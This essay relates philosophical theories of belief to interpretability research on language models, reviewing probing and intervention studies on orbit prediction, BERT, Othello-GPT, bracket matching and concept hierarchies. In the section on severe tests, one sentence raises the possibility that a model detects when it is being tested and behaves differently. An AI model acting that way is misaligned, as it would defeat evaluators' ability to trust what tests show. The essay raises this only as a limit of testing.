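Some philosophers think internal structure is only incidental to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the case of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. He behaves just as an ordinary person would, but nobody knows what is inside his head. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. If surgeons later opened his head and found nothing that worked like a sentence about field goals, it would be odd to conclude that he had never believed it.

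On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and react as if it were true. Rudolfo might store the value of a field goal as a record or work it out whenever the subject comes up. These methods differ in their engineering, but he believes the same thing either way.

Dennett's version of this view is based on how we predict behaviour. We can predict a diver's path to the water from the laws of physics, and we can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill from what hearts are for. Neither method helps much in predicting that Heddy will board up her windows and stock up on food. For that, we assume she believes a hurricane may be coming and will act sensibly, given what she wants. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. On his view, known as *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict in the first two ways but fairly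 simple to predict in this one. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would then have beliefs. He also accepts that two different sets of beliefs might fit a person's behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which set the person really has.

Beliefs are not imaginary on this view. The Encyclopedia compares them to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator.

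### Belief as a profile of dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) develops a related view called *dispositionalism*. Each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. To have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, some dispositions are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. The stereotype also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise on finding no beer in the fridge.

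No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but be too stingy to offer any to a guest. Schwitzgebel excuses this departure from the stereotype because it occurs only in a narrow range of situations and Joe still fits the rest of the stereotype. If Joe sincerely denied having any beer, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways, and would conclude that he didn't know it was there.

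On this view, the planets are an easy case. Someone who has learned that there are eight is already disposed to say that there are fewer than nine, and to be surprised by a poster showing ten. They believe both things in the same sense, however many entries their memory holds. The view also suggests why it is harder to say whether someone believes that 112 is not divisible by 3. Someone who has not worked it out might read that 112 guests sat in three equal groups without noticing anything wrong, so they match only a small part of the stereotype for that belief.

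Nobody knows whether language models have experiences. If they have none, they could match at most the behavioural and cognitive parts of Schwitzgebel's stereotypes. Dennett's version of the view does not require experience.

### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel's main argument for dispositionalism, introduced in *In Between* (2001), is that people often neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it. In one of his cases, a student can instantly recall a friend's name, Konstantin. Twenty years later, recalling it takes some effort. Later still, the former student can only pick the name out of a list, and eventually can't do even that. If believing that the friend's name is Konstantin means having a representation, there should be a moment at which the belief disappears. Schwitzgebel finds it more plausible that the person loses one disposition after another.

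In other cases, some of a person's behaviour fits a belief and some conflicts with it. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), also by Schwitzgebel, describes a man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent and would defend this in a debate. Yet he is surprised when a woman makes an intelligent remark in a meeting, and he needs more evidence to be convinced that a woman is clever than that a man is. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work has closed. The next morning he drives towards the bridge, remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and does the same again the day after. He also persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route passes the cleaner's.

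The facts don't seem to settle what these people *really* believe. A dispositionalist can describe what each of them is disposed to do and feel, and stop there. Similarly, if someone is outgoing with friends and shy at work, it would be pointless to insist that he must really be an extravert or an introvert.

If belief is a pattern of behaviour, we should expect good tests of it to disagree. Developmental psychologists argue about when children first know that objects continue to exist out of sight. Schwitzgebel expects equally good methods to give different ages, because children acquire the relevant dispositions unevenly over months or years. Two tests of a neural network during training might likewise disagree about whether it has learned a fact, without either being faulty.

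### The pressure on the stored-representation view

Defenders of the stored-representation view accept that people have beliefs they have not stored, such as the belief that there are fewer than nine planets. The obvious reason to count this as a belief is that the person would act on it and assent to it. But if those dispositions are enough here, it is hard to see why the belief that there are eight planets should require a stored representation.

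One could answer that every belief must be either stored or swiftly derivable from something stored. This keeps a role for representations, but it excludes patterns like the chess program's, since nothing the program stores implies that it should bring its queen out early. The Encyclopedia notes that a similar pattern could arise in a person. If a representationalist counts it as a belief because of the behaviour alone, the position risks becoming a form of dispositionalism. Cummins would refuse to count it, which is consistent, but then whether Rudolfo believes anything at all would depend on what the surgeons find.

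In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel adds what he calls the problem of causal specification. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, a representationalist has to say which representation caused her to go to the kitchen. It could have been "there is beer in the fridge", "there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door" or any of countless variants. It is much less clear that this question has an answer than it was for Clouseau, whose two reasons for suspecting the butler were different enough that it made sense to ask which one he used.

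Representationalists reply that dispositionalism is superficial because it describes the pattern without explaining it. Schwitzgebel agrees that something inside people explains their behaviour, but denies that a definition of belief should include a guess about what that is. He compares including such a guess to insisting that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E". In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon dispositionalism the day scientists could point to one particular structure and say that having it is what it takes to believe that your daughter is at school.

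That is a fair challenge for human brains, but it is a riskier position on language models, because researchers can look for such structures directly and change any they find.

### The representationalist reply

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), Moore and Botterill argue that a theory of stored representations explains the in-between cases better than dispositionalism does. They rely on a distinction from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* (2018) between failing to store a representation and failing to access it. If a prompt can still bring back Konstantin's name, the name is still in memory but has become harder to access.

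Moore and Botterill explain other cases differently. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doesn't defend religion in debates. They suggest that he has two conflicting beliefs, and that the setting determines which one guides him. Ben may have stored the news about the bridge but failed to access it while half awake, so he acted out of habit. A dispositionalist would say that all three people only partly match a stereotype, but this misses differences that seem real. For instance, a reminder would help Ben at once, but it is hard to think of one that would settle Antonio's mind.

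However, Moore and Botterill concede that having a representation doesn't settle what a person really believes, and that this question may have no clear answer. Schwitzgebel allows that someone like Antonio might have contradictory representations, though he would not call them beliefs. The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, but they still disagree about whether "belief" should refer to the pattern of behaviour or to its cause.

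Moore and Botterill's other, more damaging argument is that what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else in that person's mind. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates drank it. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. might leap out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether they have a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly seems to produce any typical behaviour, apart from saying so in a quiz. Moore and Botterill compare defining beliefs by their effects to defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes with each form of transport. They conclude that a belief is information, which people can use in endlessly many ways.

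Schwitzgebel can answer part of this, because his stereotypes include inferences. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena is disposed to conclude that he died on an island, and would be surprised to read that he died in Paris. But the list of such inferences has no end, and the content of the belief unites them. The most obvious explanation of how someone can draw them all is that they have that content in a form that can combine with other information. This is a strong reason to expect representations in any system that uses its information flexibly, but it is not proof. For language models, experiments with two-step questions and implanted facts provide more direct evidence.

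### Belief and mere acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) apply the behavioural view to language models. They set aside whether models have mental states and ask how researchers could find out what they want to know, such as when it is safe to trust a model. They think most of this work should start with behaviour.

Their main argument concerns the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without believing it is literally true. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe it is stable but not accept this until they have checked, because a fall would be serious. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what a person accepts varies with what is at stake.

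A probe might find a state in a language model that marks certain sentences as true. Friedman and Duede argue that a state of acceptance could also satisfy conditions like Herrmann and Levinstein's, since acceptances influence a model's output, can occur in many domains and have to be fairly consistent. For example, a model helping to prepare a court defence might treat the client's innocence as settled throughout the conversation. Probing that conversation alone could not show whether the model believed the client was innocent. A researcher would have to change the evidence and the practical stakes separately and see which change made a difference.

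Behaviour can also tell researchers what to look for inside a system. Friedman and Duede take an example from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They didn't realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

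For language models, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment, and suggest varying the prompts, the earlier text, the available tools, and the model's training and standing instructions. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the issue, their stated opinions changed significantly, and their choices shifted accordingly. This result is useful to anyone who relies on a model during a long conversation, whether or not these opinions are beliefs.

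The argument about acceptance is convincing against probes trained and tested in a single kind of context, but less so against internal methods in general, because researchers can apply the same probe while varying the evidence and the stakes. Friedman and Duede reply that designing suitable data for this would be a research project in itself. That is true, but the corresponding behavioural tests need designing too.

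### Two systems that have behaved alike so far

Behavioural tests can also miss differences that appear only on untested inputs. One calculator might have circuits that add, while another looks up sums in a table covering every pair of numbers up to 999. Tests within that range will never distinguish them, but on 1,000 + 1 the first gives the right answer and the second has no entry. Someone who had inspected how both calculators work could have predicted this.

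A dispositionalist can reply that the calculators' dispositions differed from the start. The second was always disposed to fail on 1,000 + 1, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. So the example doesn't refute dispositionalism as an account of what belief *is*, but it does count against relying on behaviour alone to find out what a system believes, since examiners see only the dispositions their tests trigger. Internal structure is evidence about the dispositions that tests miss, so even a committed dispositionalist has reason to look at it.

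Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. They admit that even these tests don't guarantee that behaviour in one context will carry over to another, and they regard the resulting caution as a virtue. That is reasonable when researchers can test each new context before it matters, but less reassuring if a model can detect when it is being tested and behave differently, a possibility Friedman and Duede also mention.

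### Has a model of planetary orbits learned Newtonian mechanics?

Another way to learn about untested cases is to give a system a new task with very little data and see how it generalises. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether a transformer that had learned to predict planetary orbits had also acquired something like Newton's mechanics. Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton explained those orbits with forces and could then solve many other problems with the same laws.

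They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences (20 billion tokens). Each sequence gave the positions of up to ten planets around a sun at regular intervals. The trained model predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

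In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on its current *state*, which consists of the masses of the planet and the sun and their relative position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct output was a different weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. For two orbits $x_i$ and $x_j$, they computed

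$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

where $\hat{m}_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$ and the average runs over all the datasets. The highest possible value is zero, which means that every copy gave the two orbits the same output. If the model generalises from Newtonian states, the value should be high for orbits in similar states and low for orbits in different ones. As a standard of comparison, the researchers used an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state directly.

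The transformer did badly. Its copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the oracle was given the masses and the transformer was not, and a planet's orbit usually reveals very little about the planet's own mass. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do depend on both masses. It still did poorly, even though they gave it the correct outputs at two points on each orbit before testing it on the rest.

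They then tested for gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on the planets of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predicted forces. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found the correct law all five times.

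Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because all five samples came from the same further-trained model. A program that searches for a formula to fit inaccurate predictions may find a different spurious formula for each sample. The search did work on the oracle's accurate predictions, so the safe conclusion is that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law.

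The study also included three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, with no indication that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. Models like these can recite Newton's law when asked, so they look like the in-between cases Schwitzgebel describes. Moore and Botterill would presumably say that the models had the law but failed to access it.

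### What the orbit study leaves open about storage

The transformer received sequences of positions, which are enough to work out much of the Newtonian state, including a planet's velocity and the strength of the sun's pull on it. The test shows that the model did not readily derive this information when a new task required it. Such a test is better than a probe for studying derived information, because a probe can't show whether the network would apply the information to a new task.

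This result is much weaker evidence about what the network had stored. Further training changes the weights, so the test measures what the model is disposed to learn, which may differ from what it already represents. The original network could have computed forces in a form that 100 examples were too few to pick out. Success would have been ambiguous too. A network might generalise in line with Newton's laws because its activations already encoded the state, or because a little training made it start computing the state.

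In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of the transformer that Vafa's team had released. The transformer represents each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and starts training with no indication that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. After training, a linear probe could predict the coordinate from a token's initial vector with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, so points on a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces. But the probe covered only the initial vectors, and the network's predictions were far more accurate than the positions the probe recovered. Later layers must have recovered the positions, perhaps in a non-linear form.

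Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, with one planet and ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With only two, a natural way to predict the next position is

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $r_t$ is the current position, $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network limited to two positions therefore has good reason to compute the force. A network with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

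In the networks that used two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but measures of the ellipse's size and shape with only about 0.9. In the networks that used a hundred, the probes recovered the ellipse measures with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Either quantity can be worked out from the other together with the planet's motion, so in Kirsh's sense the first kind of network made the force explicit and left the ellipse partly implicit, while the second kind did the reverse.

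These networks had learned the same task in different ways, but their behaviour also differed, with the longer-context networks making more accurate long-range forecasts. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. They also did not change the force represented inside a network to see whether the predicted orbit would change to match, so it remains unclear whether the networks use that representation.

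## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Suppose a linear probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a word begins a phrase, but nothing later in the network responds to that information. The information is explicit at that layer on the extraction view but not on the use view. Researchers have looked for such cases since about 2020 and have found some. They have also found cases in which the model clearly uses what the probe reads.

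### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative null space projection to erase one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final vectors. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In their main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94 per cent of the time before any removal.

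| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
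| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. Erasing phrase boundaries raised accuracy slightly, even though a probe could identify the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 59 per cent of the time.

The errors also fit the erased property. Without part-of-speech information, BERT output "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences. When it had to fill in a hidden word, its accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. This makes sense, because knowing that the missing word is a determiner narrows the candidates to a few, whereas thousands of words are nouns.

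Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not predict how much a property matters, based on a rank correlation of 0.085 between the two. But a moderate correlation would be hard to detect with only six properties, and the erasures varied widely in size, removing between 22 and 738 directions. The result for grammatical relations is particularly hard to interpret because that erasure left little of the vector intact. When the researchers supplied the correct labels again and retrained the final step, word accuracy recovered to only 74 per cent, so the erasure must have destroyed other information too.

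The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can read information the model doesn't use, though only for that task and that layer. When BERT instead had to fill in hidden words, its original training task, erasing phrase starts and ends lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Erasing them from middle layers lowered it more. Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to which layers mattered. In the same task, part-of-speech information mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only in the last layers.

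### The Othello board

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white, on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory of particular games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, predicted an illegal move only 0.02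 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, which was not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. These results suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

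To test whether the network used the board state the probe read, the researchers changed the activations step by step until the probe's output matched a board with one disc flipped. They did this at the latest position in several successive layers, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59), which could not have appeared in training.

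A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, which makes it convenient to encode each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. When the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 75 per cent using black and white.

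As in the exclusive-or problem, a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Its colour is a product of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't extract. The probe could still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which would account for much of its 75 per cent accuracy. If the explicitness of information is measured by how easily it can be extracted, ownership was explicit in Othello-GPT and colour was less so, even though each can be worked out from the other if you know whose turn it is.

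The new code also made editing simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding a vector for "empty" to erase a past move left an average of 0.02. The result seems to hold across model sizes, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can recover the board even from an Othello model with a single layer.

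### What the board does not explain

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by finding, for each position, the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the model's provisional predictions were all legal. From about the thirtieth move, roughly halfway through a game, the predictions often became legal before the probes got the whole board right. This remained true when the probes only had to be right about the squares that made each move legal, so the model was not simply ignoring irrelevant parts of the board.

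Even so, edits to the board code changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model apparently has more than one way to find a legal move. As the board fills up, most of the remaining squares become legal, so a shortcut such as "empty and surrounded by discs" may often be enough. The edits show that the board code can determine late-game predictions, but not that the network needs it to make them.

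How much the model uses the board also depends on its training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Keyon Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That version sometimes allowed a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing a few of its moves with other legal ones made most of the resulting games invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Random play reaches a far wider range of positions, so patterns that work for expert openings are less useful there.

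Vafa and colleagues also applied the method from their orbit study to Othello. Models that nearly always made legal moves did not generalise according to the board state when they learned small new tasks. A model can therefore use a representation of the board to choose moves without using it to learn a new task. This result is compatible with the interventions, which concern the original task.

It is less settled whether Othello-GPT uses information about the rules of the game. Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and trained linear probes to detect them from the model's activations. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves, and also told apart moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves made out of turn. The model had trained only on legal games, so it is unclear what it would use this information for. An illegal move may simply leave the activations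 in an unusual state that the probes detect. Cao and colleagues leave to future work the causal test of whether the model uses the information.

### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task simple enough that they knew every relevant variable in advance. Each transformer had two layers, with one attention head per layer. A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, which is called the *top of the stack*. After "([{", the top of the stack is "{", so the only closing bracket allowed is "}".

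They examined two other properties. *Depth* is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. *Distance* is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The base models used 20 types of bracket and depths of up to 10. They chose the correct closing bracket at least 98.2 per cent of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

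Probes could decode all three properties to some extent. In the largest base model, which had 64-dimensional vectors, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. In four harder versions of the task, a linear probe explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variation in depth. A probe for the top of the stack was right every time. The researchers could also read the top of the stack from the network's attention, because at each closing bracket the second layer placed at least 98 per cent of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with about 1.3 per cent if attention were spread evenly.

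They then edited the residual stream to remove the probe's directions for distance. In a separate test, they blocked attention from each closing bracket to its partner. The table shows the change in accuracy for brackets at least ten positions apart.

| Intervention | Targeted | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 directions for distance | 0.0 points | −19.7 points |
| Remove 4 directions | −0.6 | −30.1 |
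| Remove 8 directions | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| Remove 16 directions | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| Remove 32 directions | −45.8 | −75.1 |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −96.7 | −1.4 |

The last row is an average over the harder versions. In those versions, removing the directions for depth had no effect. For distance, removing random directions did much more damage than removing the probe's own, so the network could not lose just any few dimensions without harm. The prediction hardly depended on the directions the probe had found.

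Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network uses only the top of the stack, but their comparison is uneven. They tested depth and distance by removing directions, and the top of the stack by blocking attention. When they removed the probe's direction for the top of the stack from the residual stream, the effect was much smaller than when they blocked attention. If they had tested the top of the stack only by removing directions, it would have looked far less important, even though the network clearly depends on it.

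It also matters where the directions are removed. The probes read the vectors that leave the final layer, and the researchers appear to have removed the directions there. By then, attention has already retrieved the opening bracket, and only the final prediction step remains. In a further experiment, they removed the probe's directions from the vectors that the second layer compares to compute its attention. The share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by 78 percentage points when they removed 8 dimensions and by 89 when they removed 32. They report no random control for this experiment, so some of the fall may be due to general damage. But the result suggests that attention finds the bracket using some of the information the probe reads, and that the final step can then work without it.

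The safest conclusion is that the final step doesn't need depth or distance, though the network may still use them. The evidence for the attention route is much stronger. Besides the blocking result, the researchers changed the opening bracket and then replaced vectors in that run with those from the original run. Replacing the vectors at the closing bracket just before the second layer's attention step did not restore the right answer, but replacing them just after it always did.

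They found a similar mechanism in a network trained on simple sentences in which up to three distracting nouns separated a verb from the subject it had to agree with. A probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural at least 99 per cent of the time. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance, so the model did use what the probe could read.

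### Countries, professions and species

Toy networks are useful because researchers know what the right answer requires. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe can decode with what the model uses in four ordinary language models. It covered hierarchies from five domains, including one that runs from Tokyo to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia.

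Their method starts from the model's own computation. Given the text "Tokyo is part of", they use a single linear map to approximate how the model turns its early vector for "Tokyo" into its later vector for "Japan". They then run the map backwards to find a direction in the early vectors for each possible parent, such as "part of Japan". *Accuracy* is the share of items whose vector best matches the correct parent's direction. To measure *causality*, they subtract the true parent's direction and add another parent's direction at every layer. The edit succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one. They tested the method on branches of the hierarchy not used to fit it, such as Asia and Africa after fitting it on the other continents.

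Each cell below gives accuracy first and causality second.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
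| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

The scores agree fairly well for the two Llama models, except on research topics, and diverge most for Qwen3 14B. For organisms, Qwen3 14B has a higher accuracy (0.80) than Llama 3.1 8B, but its causality is only 0.12. Disturbance does not explain the successful edits, because in Llama 3.1 8B the real directions succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 0.14 per cent for random changes of the same size.

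Sakata and colleagues cite the distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses. But they kept only items whose parent the models identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so Qwen3 14B had some information about these organisms' parents that could affect its answers. Its low score means only that these particular directions do not control the answer, not that the model does not use information about the parent.

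The measure is also strict, because an edit counts as a failure even if it raises the new parent's probability to just below the old one's. A typical edit in Llama 3.1 8B moved the new parent from about fifth place among the options to third.

A test across domains shows more clearly that a direction can decode information without affecting the model's answer. Directions fitted on one domain often decoded parents in another reasonably well, but edits with them in the new domain worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. All domains seem to share some cues to the hierarchy, while the directions that affect the answer are mostly specific to one domain.

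The researchers also tested whether changing an item's direct parent would change its higher ancestors. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should then place it in Western Europe and Europe. In the hardest version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B, the new country overtook the old one in 30 per cent of cases, the new region in 56 per cent and the new continent in 63 per cent. The continent therefore changed without the country in at least 33 per cent of cases, and in those cases the model can't have inferred the new continent from the new country. The direction for "part of France" probably also contains information about Europe.

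### How much of a state is about a property?

A probe's accuracy also says little about how much of a layer's activity has to do with the property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an *encoding probe*, which reverses the usual direction. It predicts the activations from a list of known properties. The researchers then leave out one property, fit the probe again and see how much worse the prediction becomes:

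$$\text{contribution of } j = \text{UV}(\text{all properties except } j) - \text{UV}(\text{all properties})$$

UV is *unexplained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the probe does not predict. If leaving out a property does not change UV, the other properties already explain whatever it could.

They applied this to wav2vec2, a transformer that processes recorded speech. Ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately (94.5 per cent) than the current speech sound (70.3 per cent), but the encoding probe showed that speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did. In a version that the researchers had trained further to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from the top layers with accuracy well above chance, although the sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations there.

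How much of a layer's variance a property accounts for is a separate question from whether a probe can decode the property or whether the model uses it. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one that is +10 or −10 depending on the speech sound and another that is +1 or −1 depending on the speaker. If the two properties are independent, a linear probe can read both perfectly, yet the speech sound accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance. A later stage could still base its whole output on the speaker coordinate. Shen and colleagues therefore describe their method as observational, and warn that a property's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers they use to describe it.

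Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether the model uses a concept. At 19 points in training, they also measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the concept's directions, relative to random directions and to a control task. For most of their linguistic properties, this sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability. For several of them, it later fell while decodability stayed high. Small changes are a limited test, because a network may barely react to them and still fail when the information is removed.

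### Why decoding and use come apart

Probe results best match what the model uses when the task is nearly impossible without the property. A network can hardly choose a legal Othello move mid-game without information about who owns the discs, or make a verb agree with its subject without information about whether the subject is plural. The match is weaker for properties that only accompany what the task needs, such as the depth of a bracket. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the mismatch and tested them to different degrees.

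One possibility is that the property is a *by-product*. In the simplest case, it follows so directly from the input that almost any representation of the input would reveal it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe's score against a floor, which is how well a few simple features of the input predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input does:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

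In one of Garg's experiments, $U$ barely changed on a new kind of data (0.78 before, 0.82 after), although the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the lower $R^2$ did not show that the network's representation had become worse. Garg also reexamined four influential probing studies, including the work on Othello, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of the results but not others. In a similar check on BERT, grammatical properties helped an encoding probe predict the activations even when it already had a description of each word's meaning, so the grammatical information did not simply reflect which words were present.

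These checks do not cover information that the network computes for one step and then no longer needs. Layers add to the residual stream and seldom clear it, so leftover information of this kind should be common. Elazar and colleagues suggest that phrase boundaries are an example, which is consistent with the greater effect of erasing them from middle layers. The bracket experiments are also consistent with this explanation, if attention does use distance to find the right bracket. In such cases, whether the model uses the information depends on the layer.

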